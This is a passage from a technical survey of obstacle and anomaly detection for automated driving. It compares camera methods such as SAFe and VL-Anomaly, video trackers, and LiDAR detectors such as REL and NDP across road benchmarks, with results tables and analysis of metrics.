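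This can explain the FPR95 of 100 percent mentioned earlier for LostAndFound-NoKnown. If more than 5 percent of the obstacle pixels have the default score for free road, reaching 95 percent recall means flagging the whole road.

The paper reports that more than 5 percent of the obstacles got no segment. This does not quite prove that missing masks explain the unusable FPR95 on this dataset, because FPR95 is computed over pixels and the missing obstacles are mostly small. But they are the most likely cause, since the versions with Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows have no usable FPR95 here either, and all three versions use the same masks. On RoadObstacle21, the nearest-neighbour version has an FPR95 of 0.2 percent, perhaps because large obstacles supply most of the obstacle pixels there.

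Prompting only where another network is uncertain would allow a denser search there. According to the paper, this would still miss any obstacle that the other network confidently labels as road.

### SAFe combines densities and segments

SAFe, published in September 2026 by Delić and colleagues, returns to normalizing flows and uses no stand-in objects. It processes an image in five steps:

1. Two frozen DINOv3 backbones, a transformer and a convolutional ConvNeXt, produce three feature maps. The transformer is better at recognising what large objects are, while ConvNeXt keeps more local detail.
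2. A separate flow for each map estimates p(z | y), the density of the features z at each location for each known class y. The flows learn from Cityscapes patches in which one label covers more than 90 percent of the area.
3. SAFe adds up the densities, weighted by how common each class is: p(z) = Σ_y P(y) · p(z | y). It puts the three resulting maps on a common scale, sums them and reverses the sign, so unlikely features get a high anomaly score.
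4. SAM3, a newer version of SAM, finds segments from a regular grid of points. SAFe averages the anomaly score within each segment and spreads that average over the whole segment.
5. SAM3 also accepts text, so SAFe asks it for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky". It gives the pixels in these masks the lowest score in the image.

The segments from the fourth step can also serve as separate objects. The next table compares SAFe with other detectors on the hidden test images.

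| Detector | Stand-ins | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | no | 88.9 | 0.3% | 68.9 | 54.3% |
| Hölle and colleagues | yes | 91.1 | 0.2% | 94.2 | 5.8% |
| UNO | yes | 93.2 | 0.2% | 96.3 | 2.0% |
| FlowCLAS | yes | 94.2 | 0.1% | 94.3 | 6.6% |
| UEM | yes | 94.4 | 0.1% | 95.6 | 4.7% |
| SAFe | no | 95.5 | 0.04% | 95.9 | 4.1% |

SAFe has the best results on RoadObstacle21 and comes close to UNO on RoadAnomaly21. High benchmark scores evidently do not require stand-ins, although SAFe gets much of its knowledge of objects from SAM3.

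It also separates individual objects better than earlier methods. On the RoadObstacle21 part of OoDIS, its AP over objects is 41.7, compared with 27.2 for the previous best method. On PANIC, it cuts FPR95 from 35 to 23 percent, but it would still flag nearly a quarter of normal pixels.

On ISSU, a newer benchmark, SAFe reached an AP of 85.8 on obstacles in video after training on Cityscapes alone, compared with 49.1 for UNO. For anomalies elsewhere in the same scenes, UNO had a higher AP (37.2 against 28.7) but also a higher FPR95 (92 percent against 20). SAFe was worse at labelling the known classes, with an mIoU of 46 percent against UNO's 57.

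#### What each step contributes

Delić and colleagues tested the steps separately. Providing class information to the flow raised average AP from 58.0 to 68.7 in a test with one ConvNeXt feature map. The best single transformer map reached 77.5, and combining it with the two ConvNeXt maps raised this to 82.5. The effect of the SAM3 steps varied between datasets.

| Version of SAFe | RoadAnomaly AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AP | FPR95 |
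|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flows only | 89.7 | 7.6% | 60.4 | 2.5% |
| + segment averaging | 92.7 | 7.7% | 77.2 | 6.7% |
| + background suppression | 93.7 | 5.8% | 81.3 | 11.0% |

On the small obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP rose by 21 points but FPR95 more than quadrupled, which Delić and colleagues accept as a trade-off. The prompting problem may explain the increase in FPR95. An obstacle without its own segment takes on the average score of the road around it. If the text prompt "road" returns a mask that also covers the obstacle, suppression erases what remains of its score. The refinement improves most detections but can hide the obstacles that the flows detected only weakly.

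The SAM3 steps also improve other detectors. On the same images, they raised PixOOD's AP from 40.6 to 73.1 and UNO's from 81.8 to 89.1, and lowered FPR95 for both. UNO with these steps therefore beats the complete SAFe on this dataset.

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that. Even without SAM3, it would take almost two seconds.

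### Turning road confidence upside down

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, avoid having to prompt the obstacle. Their method, also from September 2026, asks SAM 2 for the road and treats low confidence within that area as a sign of an obstacle:

1. It places three points in the lower part of the image to mark the road and two in the upper part to mark what is not road. A box limits the search to the lower 70 percent of the image.
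2. Among the masks that SAM 2 returns, it selects the one with the highest predicted quality that covers more than a tenth of the image and touches the bottom edge.
3. It converts the mask's logit ℓ at each pixel into the anomaly score s = 1 − σ(ℓ), where σ maps a logit to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 5 gives 0.007, and a logit of −5 gives 0.993.
4. It groups pixels with scores above 0.5 into regions and removes those under 200 pixels, as well as large ones at the bottom edge, which usually show the car's own bonnet.
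5. Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates depth from a single image, provides a final check. The method compares each region's median depth with that of a ring of road around it and discards the region if the two are almost equal.

The depth check is meant to remove manhole covers, shadows and painted markings, which lie flat on the road. It would also remove flat debris, which Varghese and colleagues consider less dangerous. The check raised component F1 only from 48.9 to 49.6 on the LostAndFound images, but from 23.0 to 33.7 on another set of obstacle videos. AP did not change, because the check affects only the final regions.

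The prompts matter far more. AP on LostAndFound was 4.5 with a single point, 24.5 with all five points, and 71.1 with the box added. The prompt layout assumes a typical forward-facing camera, so the method may need adjustment for a different camera even though it is training-free. An obstacle close to the car could also fall under one of the points that mark the road.

On RoadObstacle21, the method reached an AP of 51.3 and an FPR95 of 3.8 percent. The AP is well above those of the older uncertainty scores but far below those of PixOOD and SAFe. On RoadAnomaly21, its AP was 14.6, about what random scores would give. Varghese and colleagues explain that they designed the method only for obstacles on the road, while many anomalies in that dataset are elsewhere. An inverted road mask also gives high scores to trees, buildings and sky, so it cannot distinguish a strange object from them.

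A pretrained backbone alone does not guarantee good results. A detector in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* uses InternImage-L but has an AP of 50.0 on RoadAnomaly, far below cDNP, which compares patch features with their nearest neighbours.

### Adding the names of known classes

CLIP places an image and a matching text close together in the same feature space. The road-gap method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses it to check suspicious cut-outs. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, March 2026) uses it to suppress false alarms across the whole image. For example, an unusually coloured sky may look odd, but it should still be close to the word "sky" in the feature space.

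Their detector, VL-Anomaly, adds an alignment module to Mask2Anomaly. Each known class has a text prompt made of 16 learned vectors followed by the class name. Training pulls the features of a road pixel towards the text features for "road" and away from those of the other 18 classes, and does the same for whole masks. The anomaly score combines three measures of support for each known class k:

s = 1 − maxₖ (0.7 · S_conf + 0.2 · S_text + 0.1 · S_img)

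S_conf is the segmentation network's confidence, S_text is the similarity between the aligned features and the text, and S_img is the similarity CLIP computes between the whole image and the text.

| Dataset | Mask2Anomaly AP | FPR95 | VL-Anomaly AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7 | 14.6% | 95.1 | 3.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3 | 0.2% | 91.0 | 0.6% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (validation) | 46.0 | 4.4% | 69.5 | 8.4% |

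The clear improvement on RoadAnomaly21 fits the aim of suppressing background. Suppressing background matters less on RoadObstacle21, where scoring covers only the road. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, nearly all the gain in AP came from text alignment. Adding S_img changed AP from 69.7 to 69.5 and reduced speed from 7.9 to 6.7 images per second. S_img has one value per class for the entire image, so it cannot show where an obstacle is.

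VL-Anomaly uses text but still trains on COCO objects as stand-ins for anomalies. He et al. set the three weights by hand using several datasets and acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Is an object still unknown after pretraining?

DINOv2, CLIP and SAM were trained on such large image collections that the training images probably include many sheep, suitcases and tyres. The backbone has therefore probably been trained on the kinds of objects that appear in the road benchmarks, even if the labelled driving images contain none of them.

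"Unknown" can mean outside the labelled classes, which is how Hölle and colleagues use the word. Their detector segments tyres and parts of trailers only partly, because Cityscapes vehicles have them too. A loose tyre in the lane may therefore count as partly "known", although it is a hazard. Under this definition, broad pretraining is simply an advantage. DINOv2 can represent a suitcase, and the detector can flag it because nothing in the labelled street scenes looks like one. Unlike outlier exposure, this does not require anyone to label suitcases as unknown.

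The other answer is that high scores are then weak evidence that a method can detect truly new objects. Nayal and colleagues attribute the advantage of DINOv2 and CLIP over Swin to their larger and more varied pretraining data. If they are right, detection could be worse for things that people rarely photograph, such as a torn strip of insulation. Some of the web photographs in RoadAnomaly21 could even have been among the pretraining images. Holding out a class no longer guarantees that it is new to the model. BDD-Anomaly removes motorcycles from the labelled training images, but a pretrained backbone has almost certainly learned from other pictures of them.

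As with outlier exposure, a detector that finds obstacles because its backbone saw similar objects in pretraining is good enough for braking for ordinary objects, but this does not show that it can find anything new. To test whether it can, researchers could pretrain two copies of a backbone, one with images of a chosen kind of object and one without, and compare how well the resulting detectors find that kind of object on the road.

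## Adding video and LiDAR

The detectors described so far process one image at a time. A car's camera records ten or more frames per second, and many automated vehicles also carry LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. Video and LiDAR could both help separate real obstacles from false alarms.

### What changes from frame to frame

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 1.4 seconds to drive from 40 metres to 20 metres away from a crate. In that time, a camera running at ten frames per second takes about 14 pictures. The crate appears in all of them and fills four times as many pixels in the last as in the first. Many false regions don't persist. A reflection or a noisy patch of asphalt may cross the threshold in one frame and drop below it in the next.

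The tracker that Varghese and colleagues added to their SAM 2 detector exploits this by treating a new region as tentative until it has appeared in consecutive frames. If flicker produced a false region at a given spot in one frame out of a hundred, and frames were independent, the false region would appear there three times in a row only once in a million tries.

However, real frames are not independent. A manhole cover that the detector mistakes for an obstacle at 40 metres will probably be mistaken for one at 38 metres too, and it grows in the image just as a crate does. Waiting for three frames also delays the detection of real obstacles. If a detector finds the crate in 70 percent of frames, its chance of finding it in all of the first three is only 34 percent, again assuming independence. Even with a perfect detector, 0.2 seconds pass between the first frame and the third, and the car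 travels nearly 3 metres in that time.

### Video datasets with staged and moving obstacles

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution* (2022) introduced Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), 20 real videos filmed from a vehicle approaching objects on the road. The objects are of 13 types, such as bags, umbrellas and toys. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, and annotators outlined the objects in every eighth frame. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 1,129 of the 8,994 frames are labelled.

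The SOS videos start only 20 metres from the obstacle, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. Researchers can use them to test whether detection stays stable at close range, but they are of little use for testing how early a method detects the obstacle. A companion dataset, CARLA-WildLife, contains simulated scenes with dogs, pylons and other objects on the road, and includes the distance of every pixel.

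Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS) adds moving obstacles, which SOS lacks. Its 44 videos show objects such as dogs, rolling balls and skateboards, and some were filmed by a stationary camera. WOS was first released without labels but now has 938 labelled frames.

### Good pixel scores and poor tracks

Software that plans a manoeuvre around a dog has to know that the region in this frame is the same dog as in the last one. The usual measure of this is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which combines three kinds of error over a whole video:

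MOTA = 1 − (misses + false objects + identity switches) / labelled objects

Each object counts once in every labelled frame where it appears. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives the same object a new number. With 100 labelled appearances, 20 misses, 30 false objects and 5 switches, MOTA is 0.45. A perfect tracker scores 1, and one that never reports anything scores 0 because it misses every object. Many false objects can bring the score far below zero.

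The table gives results that Varghese and colleagues collected for SOS and WOS.

| Detector | SOS AP | SOS MOTA | WOS AP | WOS MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 94.8 | 0.41 | 97.6 | 0.00 |
| Baseline trained on stand-ins | 85.2 | 0.32 | 94.9 | 0.13 |
| RbA | 89.5 | 0.36 | 93.8 | 0.23 |
| UNO with SAM 2 | 90.2 | 0.44 | 88.1 | 0.37 |
| DaCUP | 93.6 | −1.34 | 83.1 | −2.26 |
| SAM 2 with depth check | 93.3 | −0.03 | 74.3 | −0.03 |
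| JSRNet | 87.0 | −4.59 | 59.7 | −19.30 |

On WOS, the four detectors with the highest AP rank in the opposite order by MOTA. PixOOD, which compares pretrained features with stored examples of each class, has an almost perfect AP, but its MOTA is no better than that of a tracker that reports nothing. JSRNet's MOTA corresponds to about 20 errors for every labelled object.

One reason is that AP gives more weight to large objects, while in MOTA a false detection of 50 pixels counts as much as a missed dog. But this doesn't fully explain PixOOD's result. Its component F1, which also counts regions, is nearly the same on both datasets (47.2 on SOS and 43.4 on WOS), yet its MOTA drops from 0.41 to zero. PixOOD may have trouble linking moving objects between frames, but MOTA combines the three kinds of error, so the score doesn't show whether this is the cause.

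The tracker by Varghese and colleagues matches regions in neighbouring frames by how much they overlap. It can therefore lose a small, fast object that doesn't overlap its previous position. UNO with SAM 2 has the best MOTA on both datasets, at least partly because SAM 2 carries each mask through the video. However, this version also uses future frames, so it cannot run in a moving car.

### Networks that take several frames

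A tracker links detections after the detector has run. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* argues that the detector should take more than one frame as input, and compares single-frame and video methods on four datasets. Three are SOS, LostAndFound and LidarSOD (a set of Indian road videos). For the fourth, the researchers searched Apolloscape, a large Chinese driving dataset, for traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins standing on the road. This gave them 12,480 frames in 12 long videos, though these objects are not very unexpected.

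The main new method, CC-SAM2, keeps SAM 2, the video version of Segment Anything, frozen and trains a new decoder that outputs one mask per known class. It uses the maximum logit score to find anomalies. SAM 2 has a memory of earlier frames, so its results in one frame influence the next. A second method, HM2F-Video, combines SAM 2's image encoder with the video version of Mask2Former.

To measure stability, the paper uses video consistency (VC). It takes the pixels that belong to the obstacle in every frame of a clip and calculates what share of them the detector flags in every frame. A detector that always flags the whole image would get a perfect VC. The paper therefore calculates VC for the background too and combines the two:

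VC* = 2 · VC_obstacle · VC_background / (VC_obstacle + VC_background)

Flagging everything now gives a VC* of zero, because no background pixel keeps its correct label. The measure still doesn't account well for movement, since it uses only pixels that the obstacle covers in all frames. A ball rolling across the image may have no such pixels.

| Detector | Input | SOS AP | FPR95 | VC* | LostAndFound AP | FPR95 | VC* |
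|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | one frame | 74.4 | 21.0% | 60.2 | 10.4 | 36.1% | 52.1 |
| RbA | one frame | 86.2 | 7.7% | 44.7 | 43.0 | 94.4% | 36.5 |
| Mask2Former-Video | video | 57.2 | 15.6% | 43.1 | 60.5 | 27.3% | 35.1 |
| CC-SAM2 | video | 79.2 | 3.7% | 43.3 | 57.8 | 6.2% | 54.2 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, which is an advantage when a missed obstacle is dangerous. The case for video is weaker on the other measures. On SOS, the plain maximum logit is far more consistent than CC-SAM2, although it is computed on each frame separately. On LostAndFound, CC-SAM2 has a component F1 of 14.7, compared with 46.7 for EAM, a single-frame detector. On the long Chinese videos, CC-SAM2 is the most consistent method, but its VC* is only 8.3 and its AP only 2.1.

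More frames also made CC-SAM2 worse. In a separate test on SOS, AP fell from 65.3 with two input frames to 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. The paper plausibly suggests that the labelled frames, about three per second, are too far apart for one to help in segmenting another. The test has no single-frame version, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement comes from temporal information and how much from SAM 2's features.

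### How LiDAR measures a road

A LiDAR sensor sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has made a 60-metre round trip to a surface 30 metres away. A typical sensor stacks 128 beams vertically and spins ten or twenty times per second. Each turn produces a point cloud, a list of around 100,000 3D positions. A segmentation network can give each point a class and an anomaly score, as it can for pixels.

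LiDAR provides direct evidence that something stands above the road. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the ground and one beam should hit flat asphalt 40 metres ahead. At 35 metres, the beam is 25 centimetres above the road, so it hits a crate standing there, and the echo comes from 5 metres closer than expected. The crate's colour doesn't affect this geometry, and the sensor supplies its own light at night.

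LiDAR's main weakness is distance. If 128 beams are spread evenly over 45 degrees, neighbouring beams are 12 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 31 centimetres apart at 50 metres. About three beams therefore hit a 40-centimetre-high crate at 20 metres, but often only one does at 50 metres, where a camera still has many pixels on the crate.

### STU and its first results

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) presents a dataset for finding anomalies in point clouds. It has 72 sequences recorded from a car with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras. Two show only ordinary traffic, and 70 contain anomalies. In two of these 70, the team came across the anomalies by chance, including a bucket on a highway. The team staged the other 68 on quiet roads, where two spotters watched for traffic while a third person put out chairs, ladders, buckets or stuffed animals. They cleared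 the road whenever a vehicle approached.

A typical object in STU is less than a metre high and returns fewer than 50 points. Anomalies make up 0.03 percent of all points. The labels extend to 150 metres, but the benchmark scores only points within 50 metres because SemanticKITTI, the main training dataset, has no labels beyond that distance. The benchmark also ignores objects with fewer than five points, which excludes some of the hardest cases.

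Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several image methods to Mask4Former-3D, a relative of Mask2Former for point clouds. The best of them, an ensemble of three networks, scored an AP of only 6.9 on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set. The maximum logit scored 2.0 and 0.95, and RbA 1.6 and 0.8. Ensembles had done worse than simpler scores on road images, but here the individual networks often made wrong predictions with high confidence, such as labelling a chair on the road as a vehicle, and the disagreements between them gave at least some sign of these errors.

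The ensemble was practically useless for points 40 to 50 metres away, where its AP was 0.03, compared with 0.4 at 30 to 40 metres and 8.5 at 10 to 20 metres.

Camera detectors did much better on the same scenes. When Nekrasov and colleagues transferred the scores of four image methods to the LiDAR points in front of the car, AP ranged from 26.6 for DenseHybrid to 37.1 for RbA. The comparison is rough because it covers only the front view. FPR95 was very high, between 62 and 78 percent, which they attribute partly to differences in labelling rules and to points near image edges that don't line up with the right pixels.

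### Learning from raised patches of road

Pasting foreign objects into a point cloud is harder than pasting them into a photograph, because the number and spacing of the points have to fit the distance. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making artificial obstacles from road points. The method pulls a random patch of these points towards the sensor and lifts it by 25 to 75 centimetres. This produces a compact lump with a realistic density of points, which the network learns to treat as unknown.

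Relative Energy Learning (REL) gives the network two sets of logits, one for the known classes and an equally large one for unknown objects. The anomaly score compares them:

ΔE = log(Σ exp(unknown logits) / Σ exp(known logits))

If one known logit of 8 and one unknown logit of 1 dominate their sums, ΔE is about −7, and the point looks normal. If those logits are 3 and 4 instead, ΔE is about 1. On the STU validation set, REL reached an AP of 10.7 and an FPR95 of 9.6 percent. When the researchers used unlabelled points from the training data instead of raised patches, AP was only 1.5.

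The same group followed with Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in April. Neural Distribution Prior (NDP) shapes its raised patches with Perlin noise, a kind of smooth randomness that graphics software uses for hills and clouds, so the lumps vary more. It also uses the unlabelled points, but with a soft target of 0.9 instead of full certainty that they are unknown. Finally, it multiplies the score by a learned weight W:

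s = W · log(1 + exp(ΔE))

A small module computes W by comparing a point's logits with learned patterns for the known classes. Road and building points are so numerous that networks favour these classes, and W is meant to correct for this. Without W, the formula would rank points exactly as ΔE does.

The next table shows results on the STU test set. An object counts as found if the predicted and labelled points overlap by more than half. The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition scores.

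| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | Predicted objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.95 | 81.5% | 26% | about 1% |
| Ensemble | 5.2 | 58.1% | 17% | about 8% |
| REL | 10.2 | 21.7% | 34% | about 7% |
| NDP | 61.3 | 3.3% | 26% | about 40% |

The NDP paper describes its AP as more than ten times the previous best. That is true compared with the ensemble, but the gain over REL is sixfold, which is still very large. The learned weight that gives the method its name accounts for less than half of the gain. On the validation set, AP was 74.2 with the weight and 58.7 without it. How the unlabelled points enter the training matters more. AP was 11.0 when the researchers treated them as certain unknowns alongside the Perlin patches.

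NDP's advantage is that far fewer of its detections are false. It finds no more objects than the maximum logit does, and fewer than REL. At 95 percent recall, it would still produce many false positives. In a cloud of 100,000 points with STU's proportions, about 30 points are anomalous, and an FPR95 of 3.3 percent means flagging some 1,200 normal points to catch 28 or 29 of the anomalous ones.

### Night, rain and snow

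STU contains only clear daytime scenes. *DriveOSS*, published in October 2026, has 12,661 frames from 52 scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The car carried six cameras and a 128-beam LiDAR. Nineteen scenes show ordinary traffic, and the other 33 also contain unknown objects, such as cardboard boxes, shopping carts and wooden boards. Unlike STU, *DriveOSS* keeps the full set of 19 known classes in the scenes with unknown objects, so researchers can measure how false alarms affect the ordinary segmentation.

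| Method | Sensors | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA | LiDAR | 12.6 | 100% |
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA | LiDAR and camera | 5.8 | 100% |
| P3Former with RbA | LiDAR | 3.5 | 45.9% |
| LCPS with entropy | LiDAR | 1.4 | 47.0% |
| LCPS with entropy | LiDAR and camera | 1.6 | 54.4% |
| LIDO | LiDAR | 4.4 | 32.7% |

LIDO, which learns features for both segmentation and anomaly scoring, has the lowest false positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95), but it still flags a third of normal points as anomalies. The comparison doesn't include REL or NDP, and none of the methods were trained on the dataset's unknown objects.

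Adding a camera raised Mask4Former-3D's mIoU on ordinary scenes from 35 to 48 percent, but lowered its AP with all five anomaly scores tested. Colour and texture can evidently help a network recognise familiar things without helping it detect unfamiliar ones. Other ways of combining the sensors might still help, since the strong results of camera detectors on STU suggest that the images contain useful evidence.

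The results were also poor with a fixed threshold, which the researchers chose to catch 95 percent of unknown points in the validation scenes. In the test scenes, the points LIDO flagged overlapped the true unknown points by only 1 percent. Its mIoU on the known classes fell from 41 to 23 percent because it overwrote so many correct labels.

The paper reports its results for all conditions together, so it doesn't show how much worse each method gets in snow or at night. The combined scores mostly reflect clear scenes, which supply 47 percent of the test frames but 77 percent of the anomalous points. Each of the other conditions has just two test sequences. The paper does note that wet roads return visibly fewer points.

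### Does a car need to know that an object is new?

LiDAR could allow a simpler approach to the problem. A car could divide the space around it into small cubes and mark each one as free or occupied. It would then need only a path through the free cubes. An object such as a crate would occupy some cubes whether or not it belonged to one of the 19 classes, so the car would not need to judge whether the object was novel.

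There are good arguments for this. In one example from the NDP paper, an ordinary LiDAR network labelled an armchair on the road as road, although the measured points stood well above the surface. A map of occupied space would include the armchair, as well as the toy car that Mask2Former mistook for a real one. The Perlin lumps and raised patches used to train REL and NDP do not model any real object, so much of what these detectors learned is probably to recognise that something sticks up from the road.

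The simplest form of this approach removes the ground from the point cloud and treats whatever is left as an object. Nekrasov and colleagues tried this with the program Patchwork++. It worked at close range, but farther away and on uneven roads it often counted objects as ground or failed to remove parts of the ground. They found it very hard to adjust the settings to different terrain. When a distant crate returns only one or two echoes, software can't easily tell it from noise or a bump in the road.

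A neural network could predict the occupied cubes instead, even from camera images. But if it learned from scenes without crates, it might mark a crate's cubes as free, so unfamiliar objects would still be a problem.

Some hazards also leave little trace in such a map, and others look the same in it:

| Ahead of the car | Map of occupied space | Anomaly map |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | occupied | normal, labelled car |
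| Rock | occupied | unknown |
| Plastic bag | occupied | unknown |
| Board lying flat | often free | unknown, if it looks different from the road |
| Dog standing at the kerb | occupied | unknown |

A flat board barely rises above the road, so its LiDAR echoes arrive at almost the same time as echoes from the asphalt would. The depth check by Varghese and colleagues has a similar weakness with flat objects. Missing a board with nails in it could do harm, though missing a sheet of cardboard may not. An image-based anomaly detector might still detect the difference in colour and texture.

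Neither map is enough to tell the rock from the bag. A car should brake hard for the rock, but braking hard for the bag could cause a rear-end collision. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of materials or categories, which a large pretrained model might supply.

Knowing an obstacle's position is not always enough. When a dog runs, a sequence of frames shows its speed and direction, and a map of occupied space can track it without identifying it. When the dog stands still, the cubes it fills in the map look like those of a dustbin, so the car has a reason to slow down before the dog moves only if it recognises the dog as an animal.

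*DriveOSS* suggests combining the two ideas in future work, in a map where each cube is free, occupied by a known class, or occupied by something unknown. With such a map, a car could avoid anything solid and still use class labels where it has them. LiDAR echoes would still be sparse at long range, where cameras currently find more obstacles.

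## How performance changes across benchmarks, countries and weather

A detector that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. The table compares nine detectors on three test sets. All of SAFe's results come from Delić and colleagues (September 2026). The other detectors' results for RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown come from a survey by Shoeb and colleagues (March 2025). For RoadAnomaly21, the first four results come from *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and the other five from Delić and colleagues. F1 means component F1, and a dash means that these sources list no result.

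| Detector | Year | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | FPR95 | F1 | RoadAnomaly21 AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2016 | 15.7 | 16.6% | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2% | 10.3 | 28.0 | 72.1% |
| Entropy maximization | 2020 | 85.1 | 0.8% | 48.5 | 77.9 | 9.7% | 49.9 | 85.5 | 15.0% |
| PEBAL | 2021 | 5.0 | 12.7% | 5.5 | – | – | – | 49.1 | 40.8% |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | 87.1 | 0.2% | 50.7 | 78.7 | 2.1% | 52.3 | 42.1 | 62.3% |
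| RbA | 2022 | 95.1 | 0.08% | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6% | 59.3 | 94.5 | 4.6% |
| UNO | 2024 | 93.2 | 0.2% | 77.7 | – | – | – | 96.3 | 2.0% |
| PixOOD | 2024 | 88.9 | 0.3% | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5% | 44.4 | 68.9 | 54.3% |
| UEM | 2024 | 94.4 | 0.1% | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5% | 46.5 | 95.6 | 4.7% |
| SAFe | 2026 | 95.5 | 0.04% | – | – | – | – | 95.9 | 4.1% |

These are all test results, which can differ greatly from results on the small public validation sets. On RoadObstacle21, for example, the softmax score has an AP of 43.4 on the 30 validation images but 15.7 on the 327 test images. Test results also vary between papers. Xia and colleagues list DenseHybrid with an AP of 80.8 and an FPR95 of 6.0 percent on RoadObstacle21. Because of this variation, gaps of a few points in the table mean little.

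Some gaps are far too large to dismiss in this way. DenseHybrid and entropy maximization differ by 2 points of AP on RoadObstacle21 and by 43 on RoadAnomaly21. PixOOD has the best AP in the table on LostAndFound-NoKnown but one of the worst FPR95 values on RoadAnomaly21, probably in part because scoring on RoadAnomaly21 isn't limited to the road.

### From pasted objects to real roads

PEBAL, which trains a network to assign high energy to pasted stand-in objects, has some of the most uneven results. The validation results below come from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, and the test results from the sources used above.

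| Dataset | Validation AP | FPR95 | Test AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.1 | 1.5% | 92.4 | 1.7% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 58.8 | 4.8% | 44.2 | 6.2% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 53.1 | 36.7% | 49.1 | 40.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 10.5 | 7.9% | 5.0 | 12.7% |

Anomalies are rarer in RoadObstacle21 than in Fishyscapes Static, which explains part of PEBAL's lower AP there, but not why its FPR95 is seven times as high. The softmax score has almost the same test AP on both datasets (15.4 on Fishyscapes Static and 15.7 on RoadObstacle21). It trails PEBAL by 77 points on Fishyscapes Static but beats it by 11 on RoadObstacle21.

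Fishyscapes Static resembles PEBAL's training data, since both show objects pasted onto Cityscapes streets, while RoadObstacle21 has real objects on unfamiliar surfaces. PEBAL covers these real objects better than the softmax score does (a mean sIoU of 29.9 against 19.7), but its mean PPV is only 7.6, so most of what it flags is harmless road.

Xia and colleagues describe a weakness of energy that fits this result. Unfamiliar examples of known classes can produce weak responses in the network, which raises their energy even if one class clearly scores highest. If a pixel of dry asphalt has a road logit of 13 and much lower logits for everything else, its energy is about −13, on the normal side of PEBAL's training limits. If all the logits drop by 8 on wet gravel, the energy rises to about −5, which is in the range for stand-in objects. The softmax probabilities don't change, so the gravel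 still scores as road under softmax.

DenseHybrid also uses energy and does well on RoadObstacle21, so energy can't be the whole explanation. The underlying features matter too, since PEBAL improved greatly on RoadAnomaly when it used DINOv2 features.

### Why a new road surface looks like a new object

Snow, wet surfaces that reflect the sky and unfamiliar paving can differ from the training data as much as a crate does. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the dry roads used for training, and a detector flags anything more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. If a snowy road has a value of 16 and a crate on it has a value of 24, they are 3 and 7 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector flags both the crate and the entire road around it.

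A general warning system doesn't need to distinguish new objects from changed conditions, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* deliberately uses one density score per image to detect both. Discarding the images flagged as unfamiliar by this score improved segmentation quality on the rest.

A detector can tell the two apart by using the fact that weather changes the whole image, while a crate changes a small part of it. ATTA, a method that adapts the network while it is in use, relies on this difference. According to Shoeb and colleagues, it first uses simple features of the whole image to detect a domain shift, and adapts the network only if it finds one. It then uses more detailed features to find the pixels of unknown objects. In the snow example, a successful adaptation would move the expected value for road from 10 to about 16. The surface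 would then look normal, and the crate would still be 4 standard deviations away.

ATTA adapts through self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on new images. If the network labels a crate as road and then learns from that label, it will be even less likely to flag the crate as an anomaly. ATTA therefore adds a class for unknown objects, so that the network can assign suspicious pixels to that class instead of learning them as road. This protection depends on the first prediction, so a crate that starts with a low anomaly score could still be learned as road.

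ATTA, which adapts to the test images, has an AP of 76.3, an FPR95 of 2.8 percent and a component F1 of 36.6 on RoadObstacle21, and it nearly doubles the running time. Entropy maximization does better on all three measures without adapting. DaCUP, which compares each part of the road with the rest of the road in the same image, also has a higher AP than ATTA, at 81.5. These results don't show that adapting to new conditions beats simpler methods, though the idea is reasonable.

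### A few obstacles with very low scores

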